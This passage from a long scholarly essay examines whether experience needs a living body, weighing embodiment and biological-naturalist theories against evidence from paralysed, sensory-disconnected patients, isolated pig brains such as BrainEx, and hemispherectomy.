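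Ferrante and colleagues conclude that the results challenge both theories, and they decline to name a winner. The most serious problem for integrated information theory is the lack of lasting synchrony, and for workspace theory it is the missing second burst. Some of the results also bear on other theories, such as higher-order theories that hold that the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of what we see. Proponents of these theories also have to explain why the prefrontal cortex seems to carry so little information about which way a face is turned.

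None of this shows how small a conscious system can be. The experiment tested each theory's predictions about where in the brain its process occurs, because Ferrante and colleagues consider it difficult to test the central claims about broadcasting and integration directly. A supporter of workspace theory could respond to the results by moving the workspace to another part of the cortex, which wouldn't affect whether a small artificial workspace is conscious. Likewise, the claim that a grid of gates is conscious doesn't depend on which part of the human cortex has the highest Φ.

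The participants were also awake, had whole brains and clearly saw every picture. The experiment could therefore provide evidence that a process isn't necessary for seeing, if people saw a picture without it, but couldn't show that the process is sufficient without the rest of the brain. Even if every prediction about the back of the cortex had succeeded, that region might still need the thalamus and brainstem, or a thousandth of the region might be enough by itself.

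*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Such studies can record from single neurons, which the human experiment did not do, but testing whole animals raises the same difficulty as testing whole people. A test of how small a system can have experiences would need a case in which the theories disagree about an isolated part. For example, if surgeons could isolate the back of the cortex and keep it fully active, integrated information theory would predict that it had experiences, while workspace theory would predict none unless something else took over the functions of the frontal areas.

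## Theories that tie experience to a living body and its surroundings

The theories that the Cogitate Consortium tested describe what goes on among neurons, so they don't require a body. Other theories start from what a brain does for an animal. It keeps the body alive, acts on things, and tracks the animal's surroundings. The girl's isolated left hemisphere does almost none of this. If experience depends on one of these jobs, that hemisphere might feel nothing even if its neurons became as active as those on the other side.

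Anyone who ties experience to a living body still has to say whether the body's role is constitutive of experience or only causal. It also matters whether a simulated body could fill that role.

### Feeling and the needs of a body

A mammal stays alive only while its temperature, blood sugar, oxygen and much else remain within narrow limits. Deep parts of the brain, especially the brainstem and hypothalamus, monitor and correct these quantities. The neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks this continuous monitoring of the body also gives a creature its most basic feeling of being a self.

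Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist, argues in *The Hidden Spring* (2021) that feelings help us choose how to meet our needs when reflexes aren't enough. Reflexes deal with many needs without our noticing. But if you run short of water, you may have to look for some in surroundings you can't fully predict, and decide whether drinking is more urgent than resting. Solms thinks you feel thirst because you need to know how you are doing while you make such choices.

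Their shared argument is roughly this:

1. The most basic experiences are feelings such as thirst, pain and relief.
2. Such a feeling registers how well a creature is meeting some need.
3. Only something that has needs, and regulates itself to meet them, can register this.
4. All other experiences, such as seeing a colour, occur only in something that already has feelings.
5. So a part that regulates nothing has no experiences at all.

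Only the fourth step rules out isolated cortex, and it is hard to establish. It is not obvious that seeing the blue of the sky has anything to do with needs, as thirst does. Damasio and Solms point out that damage to the upper brainstem can abolish consciousness, but we would also expect this if the brainstem only kept the cortex excitable.

The third step needs qualifying, because you can feel thirsty when your body has plenty of water. Damasio allows for this with his "as-if body loop", in which the brain activates its map of the body as though the body had changed. The body's present state therefore seems to be only a causal condition of a particular feeling. The brain's regulating system is a better candidate for a constitutive condition.

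Damasio suspects that a brain without a body might have "some mind" if experimenters imitated the body's signals at the cut ends of the nerves (quoted in Thompson and Cosmelli, *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, 2011). But he adds that they would then have made a "body surrogate", and that they probably couldn't match the signals a real body sends back when the brain reacts to something. Solms proposes to test his theory by building an artificial agent with its own needs, which suggests that he doesn't think the needs have to be those of a biological body.

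Both theories give reason to doubt that cortex alone could have experience, but neither clearly gives reason to doubt that a brain with its brainstem and a good substitute for the body could. Patients who have lost nearly all movement and bodily sensation are only a partial test, because their brainstems still regulate living bodies.

### Whether the matter has to be alive

Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defines biological naturalism as the view that only living things, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious. Biological naturalists would therefore not accept an artificial agent as conscious unless it was also alive.

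One argument that experience doesn't require living neurons is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace your neurons one by one with silicon devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Since your behaviour never changes, it seems arbitrary to say that your experience stops at some point. As Seth reports, Peter Godfrey-Smith objected in 2016 that your behaviour would change, because what a neuron does depends on its metabolism, on electromagnetic fields and on fine details of timing, which a silicon device would not fully reproduce. Seth adds that nitric oxide, which neurons use for signalling, passes straight through cell membranes, so the replacements would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire both to send signals and to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds.

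This makes an exact silicon replacement unlikely, but we still don't know whether experience needs the housekeeping. A postman's round delivers letters and keeps him fit, but the letters would arrive just as well by van. Seth accepts that these considerations don't prove that silicon can't be conscious, and he adds a positive argument:

1. What you perceive is your brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. The brain keeps revising the guess to reduce prediction error, the difference between the signals it expects and those it receives.
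2. The brain also makes guesses about the inside of the body, mainly in order to control it. For instance, it can predict the blood pressure the body needs and then make the prediction come true. Seth thinks this helps explain why emotions feel good or bad, while the things we see have shapes and locations.
3. Self-regulation continues down to single cells, which constantly rebuild their own material and boundaries. A car factory makes cars, but it doesn't make itself.
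4. According to the free energy principle, anything that maintains itself in this way minimises a quantity called free energy, which under certain assumptions amounts to prediction error.
5. So metabolism, feeling and perception are deeply continuous, and experience probably depends on living matter.

The conclusion doesn't follow just because cells and brains minimise the same quantity. A soap film and a hanging chain both settle into a shape that minimises energy, but neither depends on the other. Seth thinks cells and brains are more closely connected, because metabolism supplies the energy for the brain's predictions and accurate predictions save energy. But he notes that researchers still dispute what the equivalence means, and he says his case may be wrong.

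Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, agrees that consciousness depends on biology but rejects this explanation. If animals acted in order to make their sensory signals predictable, the best policy would be to stay in a dark room. A male funnel-web spider can spend decades in his den, ambushing passing prey, but no female will come to him there, so to mate he has to go out and face many uncertainties. Seth answers the dark-room objection by saying that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping things the same, and that the spider's body would be fine if he stayed in his den.

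Coral spawning is another example of action that doesn't serve prediction. Corals release eggs and sperm into the sea, which succeeds only if others of their species do so at the same time. A coral that gets the timing right never finds out, so its success can't make its later sensations more predictable. If Godfrey-Smith is right that action doesn't generally serve prediction, biological naturalists need another explanation of why metabolism matters to feeling.

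In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner questions which properties of living things are supposed to matter for consciousness. Engineers already use predictive processing in AI, and they are building robots with bodies, as well as chips that work in continuous time. If consciousness depends on one of these properties, a suitably designed machine could be conscious. If biological naturalists instead choose whatever machines currently lack, they will have to change their answer whenever engineers reproduce it. *If machines cannot be conscious, how would we know?* makes the related demand that biological naturalists offer experimentally testable predictions.

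Kleiner suggests defining biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description captures what makes organisms conscious. His definition adapts Putnam's account of pain and keeps the clause that no creature in pain has parts with the same kind of organisation. But suppose that pain depends only on organisation, and that some creatures in pain do have such parts, as Block's colonists do once their bodies contain inhabited ships. Kleiner's definition would then apparently make biological naturalism true for a reason unrelated to biology.

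Biological naturalism also doesn't settle how large a subject of experience must be. The neurons in the girl's isolated hemisphere and those in an organoid are alive and keep rebuilding themselves. Seth thinks a body is very important and perhaps necessary, because his argument rests on the need to stay alive. However, he finds it conceivable that experience requires living matter but not a body, and he mentions organoids as a test case. He also discusses Nick Lane's proposal that the voltage across a bacterium's membrane, which reflects the state of the whole cell, could be a physical basis for feeling. If so, a whole organism might be enough for experience even if it had only one cell.

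Seth distinguishes a weak form of the view, in which only living things can carry out the functions that experience requires, from a strong form, which he favours, in which the living material is part of the basis of experience. A simulated body would not be enough on the strong form, and we would have no good reason to expect it to be enough on the weak one. As Seth says of simulated rain, "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." The comparison helps only if experience is more like rain than like chess, since a computer that plays chess makes real moves. A robot that had to maintain its own energy supply would be closer to a living body, but it still would not produce its own material as a cell does.

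### A vat that works like a body

Enactive theories connect experience with what a creature does. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, describes perceiving as a way of acting and compares it to a blind person tapping their way around a cluttered room. He holds that seeing involves practical knowledge of how things will look as you move, so only a creature with a body like ours could see as we do.

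Thompson and Cosmelli extend this idea to whether something is conscious at all. They think consciousness is a process by which a whole organism regulates itself while interacting with its surroundings. They support this by asking how anyone would build the vat in the philosophers' story of a brain in a vat.

Even keeping a brain alive in a vat would be difficult. Blood flow normally increases wherever neurons become more active, so the vat's pumps and filters would have to adjust the supply of fluid to each region from moment to moment. Much of the brain's activity starts within the brain itself, so an outside operator couldn't plan these adjustments in advance, and the brain and vat would have to regulate each other.

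The vat also has to provide sensory signals. When you move your eyes, the signals in your optic nerves change to match. The vat would have to do this for every fibre, following the brain's commands to muscles that are no longer there, without disrupting the life support. Nobody could store all the signals in advance, because there are too many possible sequences of movements. Thompson and Cosmelli think the best solution, and probably the only one, is to give the brain artificial sense organs and a means of acting that it can control. The vat would then be what they call a body, a self-sustaining system that controls its own interaction with the world. They would therefore accept an artificial body but not a virtual one.

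This is a strong argument about a brain living a normal life for years. A few seconds of experience might require less, perhaps only a recording of the right signals, as in Zuboff's cartridges. Thompson and Cosmelli would reply that a real brain wouldn't stay synchronized with a recording, since tiny differences in its activity can quickly grow. But they leave open whether a brain with cruder inputs could still be conscious in some way, which is the question we have about a hemisphere or an organoid.

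It also doesn't follow that the substitute body is part of the experience. A fish tank has to supply oxygen and remove waste as the fish requires, much as a pond would, but the tank isn't part of the fish. Thompson and Cosmelli say they are mainly concerned with explanation, and that we can't explain consciousness by neurons alone if we can't separate what neurons do from what the body does. They still accept that two creatures in the same brain state might always have the same experience. Someone who thinks only the brain constitutes experience could therefore agree with everything they say about building the vat.

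### Nerves outside the brain

In *Toward a Well-Innervated Philosophy of Mind*, Aranyosi argues that the peripheral nerves, which connect the brain and spinal cord to the rest of the body, are part of what constitutes experience. He thinks pain, for example, is a state of the whole nervous system, including these nerves. Philosophers usually treat them as only carrying signals to where experience happens.

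Aranyosi imagines a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that has to produce the experience of lying in bed with nerve damage that makes the feet painfully sensitive. When a cat pokes one foot, the computer can send the brain the right signals only if it has something that works like the damaged nerve fibres and like the spinal cord circuits that increase or reduce pain signals. If the brain sends a command to roll over, the computer has to change the pressure on the skin to match. Aranyosi concludes that the computer has to contain working equivalents of the nerves and spinal cord, and that these are part of the pain.

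However, the example would be the same if the nerves only caused the pain. A computer might have to imitate the wear on an old record player's needle to reproduce the player's exact sound, but this wouldn't make the needle part of the sound.

Aranyosi also imagines that surgeons disconnect the pain nerves in his body from his own brain and connect them to the brain of another man, John. When Aranyosi has a gallstone, his body doubles up and screams. He thinks that the system of his nerves and the pain areas of John's brain is in pain, and that the only puzzle is whose pain it is. But if John says it hurts, we could equally say that the pain is in John's brain and that Aranyosi's nerves are causing it.

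Aranyosi uses the view that pain includes peripheral nerves to answer an objection some philosophers raise against functionalism. They argue that even the water in a bucket might pass through states as complex as a brain's, which would seem to make the bucket conscious. Aranyosi replies that the bucket isn't conscious because it has no nerves to connect those states with the world. He thinks that if someone attached two human arms to the bucket so that they pulled away from anything harmful, the combined system would be in pain. His view therefore requires peripheral nerves for pain, but not an ordinary brain or a whole organism.

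He denies that a brain in a vat could be conscious, because the brain and computer exchange only electrical signals, and nothing in the computer can count as harmful. But the cat's paw wasn't harmful either. He could reply that pain fibres are those that normally respond to harm, even if a particular touch is harmless. Their link with harm would then depend on their function rather than on what is happening to them now.

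### Causes and constituents

Ned Block mainly criticizes Noë for confusing what causes an experience with what constitutes it. Thompson and Cosmelli report that Block accepts that we need bodies and practical skills to have the perceptual experiences we do. But he thinks the same experience would occur if the same brain state came about in some other way. His example is a brain that forms in empty space when particles come together by chance in the right arrangement.

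Thompson and Cosmelli answer that a disembodied brain does not experience anything, just as a disembodied stomach does not digest. The comparison is fair if experience is a relation to something outside the brain, as digestion is a relation to food. If experience is more like the contractions of the stomach wall, which could go on without food, the comparison supports Block. Thompson and Cosmelli also doubt that neurons floating without blood vessels or supporting cells could hold together long enough to have an experience. But Block could include the vessels and supporting cells, since they are part of an ordinary brain.

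They suggest that Block locates the whole basis of an experience in its core realizer, which doesn't fit his remark about the face area in a bottle. Block can hold that the whole brain is enough for experience without holding that any small part of it is.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity matches the content and timing of experience. Damage to the brain areas that represent part of the body can end feeling in that part, while amputees can feel pain in a limb they no longer have. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that these findings come from people who are already conscious, so they don't explain why anyone is conscious at all. Their reply is a good reason to include the brainstem in the minimal sufficient system. But the brainstem is also in the head, and we can't conclude that the heart or the immune system is part of an experience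 just because the brainstem constantly exchanges signals with the body.

Clark reviews several arguments that the physical basis of some experiences extends into the body and the world, and finds them all flawed. In a passage that Thompson and Cosmelli quote, he also suggests that experience may require groups of neurons to fire together with millisecond precision. The body passes on only slower changes, so it could influence this firing but not be part of it.

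They object that light reaches the first stages of visual processing much faster than the brain builds up coordinated activity, so the body isn't always slower than the brain. They also think Clark explains at most how the contents of experience change, not the more stable background of being awake. Even if he is right about the timing, a fast process can have slow constituents. For example, a ripple may cross a pond in a few seconds, but the water it passes through is part of it, even though that water was there all day.

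Hanna's *Minding the Body* (2011) describes Clark's conclusion as a cautious one, based on the lack of a decisive argument for counting the body and the world as constituents of experience. That conclusion is reasonable only if we should assume that something is not a constituent until someone gives a good reason to include it. Researchers usually assume this when they look for the smallest system sufficient for experience, but the assumption doesn't help us tell which parts of the brain we could also leave out.

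### What felt qualities keep track of

Fred Dretske and Michael Tye, in books published in 1995, connect experience to the world through representation. They argue that when you look at a ripe tomato and try to attend to your experience, you find only the tomato's redness and roundness. They conclude that what it is like to see the tomato depends entirely on how your experience represents things as being. Their view raises the question of how a brain state can represent anything.

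Dretske and Tye answer that a state represents something because it has a certain connection with that thing. A car's speedometer represents speed, even when it is broken and gives the wrong reading, because its job is to indicate speed. A pointer that moved in the same way inside a clock would not represent speed. In Dretske's version, natural selection gave our sensory states the job of indicating things like colour. In Tye's, sensory states represent whatever they would track under the best conditions. In both versions, what a state is supposed to track is part of what makes it feel the way it does, so two brains could be in exactly the same physical state and still differ in what they feel.

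But Dretske's view doesn't require a working body during the experience. A broken speedometer still has the function of indicating speed, and if you dream of a tomato, your visual states are still of the kind that evolved to indicate red things. So on his view, the girl's isolated hemisphere could still have sensory experiences, provided it also has the systems that normally use the information. A brain removed from its body could too, with or without a simulated body.

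A brain grown or built from scratch, by contrast, has no evolved function, although it may resemble something that does. On Tye's version, its states might come to represent things in a simulated world if they tracked them reliably enough. This would be harder on Dretske's version, because the states did not evolve to track those things. In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, Croxford and Bayne (2024) argue that because consciousness requires both embodiment and representation, organoids without sensory or motor connections are not conscious.

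The same condition would apply to a device that produced only pleasure. Its pleasure would have to represent something, such as a benefit to a body, and a circuit that had never had that function would feel nothing. Stuart Armstrong has similarly worried that hedonium's states would lack meaning.

### A duplicate without a past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys him, and by chance turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home and talks to his friends. If it then burned its hand on the stove, its nerves would set off the same brain activity as Davidson's would have, and most people think it would feel pain.

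If they are right, felt qualities don't depend on evolutionary history, because the copy has none. Dretske instead accepts that the copy feels nothing, which is very hard to believe. The copy would insist that it was in pain, and its insistence would have exactly the same physical causes as Davidson's. No examination of its body could reveal what was missing. If you had come into existence in the same way yesterday, with apparent memories of a long life, you would be just as sure that a toothache hurt as you are now.

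Dretske could reply that we have no experience of such copies and that our intuitions about them are based on ordinary people, who all have histories. That is a reason to be less confident in those intuitions, but it doesn't explain how events that ended before Davidson was born could determine whether he is in agony or feels nothing, when they make no difference to his nervous system now.

Tye (2000) avoids this result by arguing that the copy can have experiences without a history, because its states can track things well enough. But a view on which felt qualities depend on what states track now is open to another of Block's objections, "Inverted Earth" (1990). Block imagines a planet where everything has the opposite colour to its colour on Earth, so the sky is yellow. Scientists take you there and put colour-inverting lenses in your eyes. The sky still looks blue to you, and your visual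 system responds as it did on Earth. After many years, the state you have when you look at the sky might come to track yellow. If felt quality depended on tracking, the sky would then look yellow to you, even though your brain had not changed in any relevant way and you had noticed no difference.

A theory based on evolution handles this case better, because living elsewhere for a few years doesn't change what a person's visual system evolved to do. But it has more trouble with Davidson's copy. In both cases, Block can say that experience stays the same because the brain does.

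His view seems to me the more plausible one about whole brains, but it doesn't settle what happens in their parts.

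## Conscious brains cut off from body and world

If moving around in the world or sensing it were part of experience itself, people who lost these abilities would stop having experiences. Illness, drugs and sleep take away some or most of these abilities, yet many people can describe afterwards what it was like. Experimenters have gone further with animals, keeping brains alive without a working body, but the animals could not report anything.

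### Losing movement

A stroke in the front of the pons, part of the brainstem, can cut the fibres that carry commands to nearly every muscle. Bayne and colleagues explain that one nerve usually still allows the patient to blink and look up and down. People with this condition, called locked-in syndrome, can communicate through these movements, so they are clearly conscious. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French journalist, dictated a memoir by blinking one eye while an assistant recited the alphabet.

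Some patients lose even these movements. It is reasonable to think they stay conscious, since someone who could compose a chapter by blinking would be unlikely to lose consciousness just because he could no longer blink.

In *The lack of cerebral effects of d-tubocurarine* (1947), Scott Smith and three colleagues describe an experiment on Smith himself. Some doctors thought that curare, which blocks signals from nerves to muscles, might also make patients unconscious. Smith took more than twice the dose that would stop his breathing, and a colleague ventilated his lungs. He answered questions with small movements until he could make none. When the drug wore off, he accurately reported what people had said and done while he was completely paralysed.

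These cases are strong evidence that experience doesn't require movement at the time, but weaker evidence against Noë's view of seeing, because Smith still had his practical knowledge of how things look as one moves.

Smith and most locked-in patients could still see, hear and feel. The vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem, kept working, and so did the blood supply. Blood chemistry can produce feelings without muscle activity. In 1990, Robert Banzett and colleagues raised the carbon dioxide level in the blood of fully paralysed volunteers, who felt a strong need for air although a machine was breathing for them.

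### Losing sensation

People who go blind can often still picture things, dream in images and have vivid visual hallucinations. Bayne and colleagues mention that, similarly, some people who go deaf hear music that isn't there. We know about these experiences from people's reports, and the hallucinations are especially good evidence because nobody has asked the person to imagine anything.

So visual experience doesn't require current signals from the eyes. It may require past signals, since people blind from birth generally don't report visual images. A blind person's brain also still receives signals from the other senses and the rest of the body.

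Injury to the spinal cord high in the neck stops most feeling from the body below, so it is a partial test of William James's theory that emotions are feelings of changes in the body. James thought that without the pounding heart and the trembling, all that would remain of fear is a cold judgement that you were in danger.

George Hohmann's *Some effects of spinal cord lesions on experienced emotional feelings* (1966) reports interviews with 25 men with spinal cord injuries. They generally said that they felt less anger and fear than before, and the loss was greater in men injured higher on the spinal cord. Some still shouted or swore when the situation called for it, but felt the anger less intensely. However, the men were more easily moved to tears.

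In *Autonomic arousal feedback and emotional experience*, Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher (1988) found that spinal injuries had less effect on emotion. Many of their participants with spinal injuries reported strong emotions, sometimes stronger than before the injury. The researchers concluded that noticing bodily arousal may intensify an emotion but isn't necessary for having one.

Both studies asked people to compare their feelings with memories that could be years old, and a man's anger might fade because he has grown older or lives a quieter life. But even Hohmann's participants had emotions. James could reply that they still had some bodily feedback, because the vagus nerve doesn't pass through the spinal cord. They could also feel their faces, and hormones still reached their brains in the blood. The studies therefore count against the idea that emotion needs feedback from the whole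 body, but it may still need some.

### Losing both

During a dream, people lose both most sensation and most movement. They usually report the dream only after waking, so they might have made it up as they woke. Keith Hearne and Stephen LaBerge independently answered this doubt by studying lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming. Sleep doesn't paralyse the eye muscles, so the dreamers could signal with a pattern of eye movements they had agreed on beforehand, while recordings showed that they were asleep.

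However, the dreaming brain is only partly disconnected from the body and world. In *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (2021), Konkoly and colleagues report that some lucid dreamers heard simple sums and signalled the right answers. The sleeping brain also still regulates breathing and circulation.

In *Dreaming* (2015), Jennifer Windt discusses reports of dreams in which the dreamer had no body and was only a point from which things were seen. These reports are evidence that an experience need not include a feeling of having a body. They don't show that the experience could have occurred without a body, because a body may be needed to produce even an experience that doesn't include a feeling of having one.

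Ketamine can block signals from both the outside world and the inside of the body so thoroughly that surgeons can operate. Patients don't respond, yet some later describe vivid and occasionally terrifying experiences. These experiences could have happened while the drug was wearing off, because their exact timing can't be determined from memory. Researchers have therefore also applied a magnetic pulse to the cortex during ketamine anaesthesia and measured how complex the brain's electrical response was. Bayne and colleagues report that this measure detects consciousness in dreams and under ketamine. Patients given ketamine usually keep breathing on their own, so the brainstem is still regulating a living body.

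In Guillain-Barré syndrome, the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. In the most severe cases, patients can't move at all, not even their eyes, and lose much of their sensation. The reflexes that doctors use to test the brainstem can also disappear, so the patient may seem brain-dead even though scans show an undamaged brain.

Several kinds of evidence suggest that these patients can be conscious. While they can still communicate, many describe vivid dreams and hallucinations, including some like those of astronauts in weightlessness. After they lose all movement, their brain waves may still look like those of someone awake, and some patients' brains respond to spoken commands. People who recover are often confused and remember little, but some recall being vividly conscious while completely paralysed.

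The loss of sensation is severe but not total, as the responses to speech show. A patient's experience sometimes becomes more vivid as the peripheral nerves fail. We might expect it to fade if these nerves are part of what constitutes experience, as Aranyosi argues. He could say that the remaining nerves are enough, or that his claim is mainly about experiences such as pain.

### A patient who could not hear the question

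*Probing consciousness in a sensory-disconnected paralyzed patient* (Rohaut, Raimondo and colleagues, 2017) describes the most nearly complete disconnection in which someone still gave a sign of consciousness. A 63-year-old man had a brainstem stroke after bowel surgery. He woke up but made no deliberate movements. His eyes bobbed up and down without following anything, and he didn't react to loud noises or pain. On the standard scale, he was in a vegetative state, meaning he was awake but showed no sign of awareness.

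The scans, however, showed damage where doctors would expect it in locked-in syndrome, and the connections in the upper parts of his brain looked normal. Further tests showed that he was severely deaf and that few signals from his limbs were reaching his cortex. He might have failed to follow instructions only because he hadn't heard them. His deafness also ruled out the usual test for hidden consciousness, in which doctors ask a patient to imagine something and look for the matching brain activity.

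Rohaut and colleagues instead used a computer program trained on recordings from other patients. It used features such as the complexity of the brain's electrical activity and how much information distant areas shared. It gave a 71% probability that he was at least minimally conscious rather than in a vegetative state.

This encouraged the team to keep trying to communicate with him by sight. Within a week, his eyes followed a mirror. Later, when they showed him a large arrow pointing up or down, he repeatedly looked in that direction for many seconds.

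A probability of 71% is not very strong evidence, and the arrow was the decisive test. He could see the arrow only because he was not completely disconnected. His pupils also reacted to light, he blinked when something touched his eye, and he still had a cough reflex, so Bayne and colleagues overstate the case when they describe it as complete sensory and motor disconnection. If he had lost his remaining vision, the program's result would have been much the same, but nobody could have checked it.

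### Brains supported by machines

In everyone described so far, a living body supplied the brain with blood. According to *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*, people lose consciousness within 30 seconds if their circulation suddenly stops. The heart is only a causal condition of consciousness, though, since a pump can replace it.

Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues (2023), in *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)*, used a pump to give a pig's head its own circulation. They programmed the pump to reproduce the pulse they had recorded from the animal, and used clamps to stop blood from reaching most of the rest of the body. In the two pigs whose results they report, electrodes on the surface of the brain and deep inside it recorded almost the same activity as before for up to five hours.

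Shariff and colleagues describe this as a way to study the brain independently of most of the body. They did not cut the spinal cord or the vagus nerve, but organs that had received no blood for hours are unlikely to have sent normal signals. The brain's electrical activity evidently didn't depend on those signals. It is unclear whether the pigs felt anything, because they were under anaesthesia. The main drug during the recordings was ketamine, which doesn't always prevent experience in people.

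In this experiment, the pump only repeated a recorded pulse, and the brain's own blood vessels could distribute the blood. Life support in a vat might therefore be much simpler, at least for a few hours, than Thompson and Cosmelli suggest when they argue that nobody could plan the blood supply in advance.

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury*, separated pigs' heads from their bodies. They anaesthetised the animals, stopped their hearts, cut through the spinal cord at the base of the neck and connected each head to a machine that supplied warm, oxygenated blood. In most of the experiments, the blood also passed through the pig's liver. They looked for alpha and beta waves, relatively fast brain waves common in waking people.

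| Time without blood | Liver connected | Alpha or beta waves over six hours |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 minutes | No | Appeared within 30 minutes, but disappeared after 3 to 5 hours in four of five brains |
| About 14 minutes | Yes | Lasted to the end in all five |
| 30 minutes | Yes | Lasted to the end in four of five |
| 50 minutes | Yes | Lasted to the end in all five |
| 60 minutes | Yes | Present in all for 3 to 4 hours, then disappeared |
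| 240 minutes | Yes | None |

The liver evidently helped keep the brain active. Guo and colleagues found that it supplied more ketone bodies, which the brain can use as fuel, though they couldn't identify everything it did. The liver looks like a causal condition of brain activity, because a suitable chemical supply could presumably replace it.

*The Applications and Future Prospects of Organ Medicine* states that supporting the brain and liver together has "restored signs of consciousness". That is true only if fast brain waves count as such a sign. Guo and colleagues say that researchers consider these waves to represent conscious activity, but people in some comas also have alpha waves. The pigs had also received zolazepam, a sedative related to Valium, and such drugs can increase beta waves. The heads still had their eyes, ears and facial nerves, so even if the brains were conscious,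 they may not have been islands of awareness.

### BrainEx

The best-known attempt to revive an isolated brain was an earlier study by Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019), *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*. They obtained the heads of pigs killed for food at a slaughterhouse. They removed most of the skull and separated each brain from the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Four hours after death, they connected the brain's arteries to a system called BrainEx. For six hours, it pumped in an artificial fluid at body temperature, containing drugs to protect the cells and haemoglobin to carry oxygen.

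Brains that received no fluid decayed, and those that received a simpler fluid swelled until nothing could flow through them. The BrainEx brains kept their structure and used oxygen and glucose. Their blood vessels widened in response to a drug, and their immune cells reacted to a bacterial substance. When Vrselja and colleagues cut slices from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, neurons in the slices could still fire and receive signals from one another.

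Electrodes on the surface of the whole brains recorded no overall activity at any point. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* treats the preparation as a brain in a vat, but it was not the conscious one that philosophers imagine. The evidence of working synapses came from a few neurons in the slices, so it is evidence that cells survived, not that the whole brain was processing anything.

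The fluid contained drugs that block neural activity, which may partly explain the flat recordings. Preparing the slices washed these drugs out, which could explain why neurons in the slices were active. But the four hours without blood may have mattered more. Guo and colleagues also found no alpha or beta waves after four hours, although they used a different fluid and connected a liver. Vrselja and colleagues say they don't know whether the whole brain could become active again with longer treatment.

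The researchers had anaesthetics ready and planned to cool the brain if organised activity returned, because they didn't want to risk making it suffer. If someone repeated the experiment without the blocking drugs and found such activity, we would have to ask whether the brain was conscious, with no report from it to go on.

Earlier experiments had produced isolated guinea pig brains that were more active in some ways. Researchers removed the whole brain and kept it in a cool, oxygenated fluid without blocking drugs. According to Bayne and colleagues, electrical signals still passed along chains of several neurons, and the connections between neurons could still change with use. This is better evidence of a working network than the BrainEx slices provide. But signals can also travel through many synapses in an unconscious brain, for example during dreamless sleep, so these brains may have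 had no experiences either.

### What the body was still doing

The evidence from people who could report their experiences is strong enough to reject the claim that every experience requires current movement or rich sensory contact with the world. This evidence covers minutes or hours, and perhaps days in severe Guillain-Barré syndrome. Bayne and colleagues suggest that a brain might need outside signals to stay conscious for longer. Those signals could then be a causal condition for consciousness in the way that food is for thinking, since a person can still think clearly several hours after a meal.

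The evidence that experience doesn't need feedback from the body is weaker. Spinal injury, ketamine and Guillain-Barré syndrome each remove a different part of this feedback, and people can still have experiences, but this doesn't show that they could without all of it. Someone might be able to lose either the vagus nerve or the spinal cord without losing emotion, but not both. Blood chemistry could also carry enough information about the body to make up for lost nerve signals.

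This evidence barely challenges Damasio's and Solms's theories, because everyone who reported an experience still had a brainstem and a living body. The pigs' brains were separated from more of the body's normal support, but nobody knows whether they had any experiences. A proper test would require an isolated brain with good evidence of consciousness, and a way to find out whether its own regulating systems were necessary for that consciousness.

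None of these cases could show whether experience also requires living matter or a history in a body, because every brain was alive and had developed in an animal that could move and sense.

These cases also don't show how much of the brain experience needs, since sleep and curare leave the brain intact. Even the man whom Rohaut and colleagues studied, whose stroke had destroyed part of his brainstem, had enough of it left to wake up. Experience can continue when the brain is cut off from the body and the world, but this doesn't mean that one part of the brain could sustain it alone.

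## Brain parts left after surgery or injury

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a large part of someone's brain to stop severe epilepsy. Some of the parts left behind still control a voice or a hand, while others control neither.

### Living with one hemisphere

In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove a whole diseased hemisphere. The American neurosurgeon Walter Dandy described the operation in 1928 in patients with brain tumours. Most patients since then have been children with epilepsy, and they are plainly conscious afterwards.

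Disconnecting a hemisphere and leaving it in the skull affects daily life in much the same way. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) describes two boys with disconnected right hemispheres. Both were weak on one side and had lost half of their field of vision, but they could walk, run and draw. One went to an ordinary high school and spoke three languages. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports IQ scores from 47 to 102, with a median of 77, for 22 people after the same operation, though the disease and the seizures may account for much of the loss.

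These patients had months or years to adapt. The Wada test, in which doctors briefly anaesthetise one hemisphere, shows what the other can do before it has time to reorganise. Doctors usually use the test to find out which hemisphere controls speech. When that hemisphere is anaesthetised, the patient may be unable to talk but still respond with the hand that the other hemisphere controls.

In all these people, though, the working hemisphere is still connected to the thalamus, the brainstem and the body, so it isn't an isolated part.

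### Cutting the bridge between the hemispheres

In a split-brain operation, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Both hemispheres stay connected to the thalamus, the brainstem and the body. According to *A little history goes a long way* (2020), patients seemed so little changed by the operation that Roger Sperry, a brain researcher at Caltech, began experiments on cats and monkeys to find out what the fibres were for. He also cut the animals' optic nerves where they cross, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. An animal that had learned a task with one eye often had to learn it again with the other.

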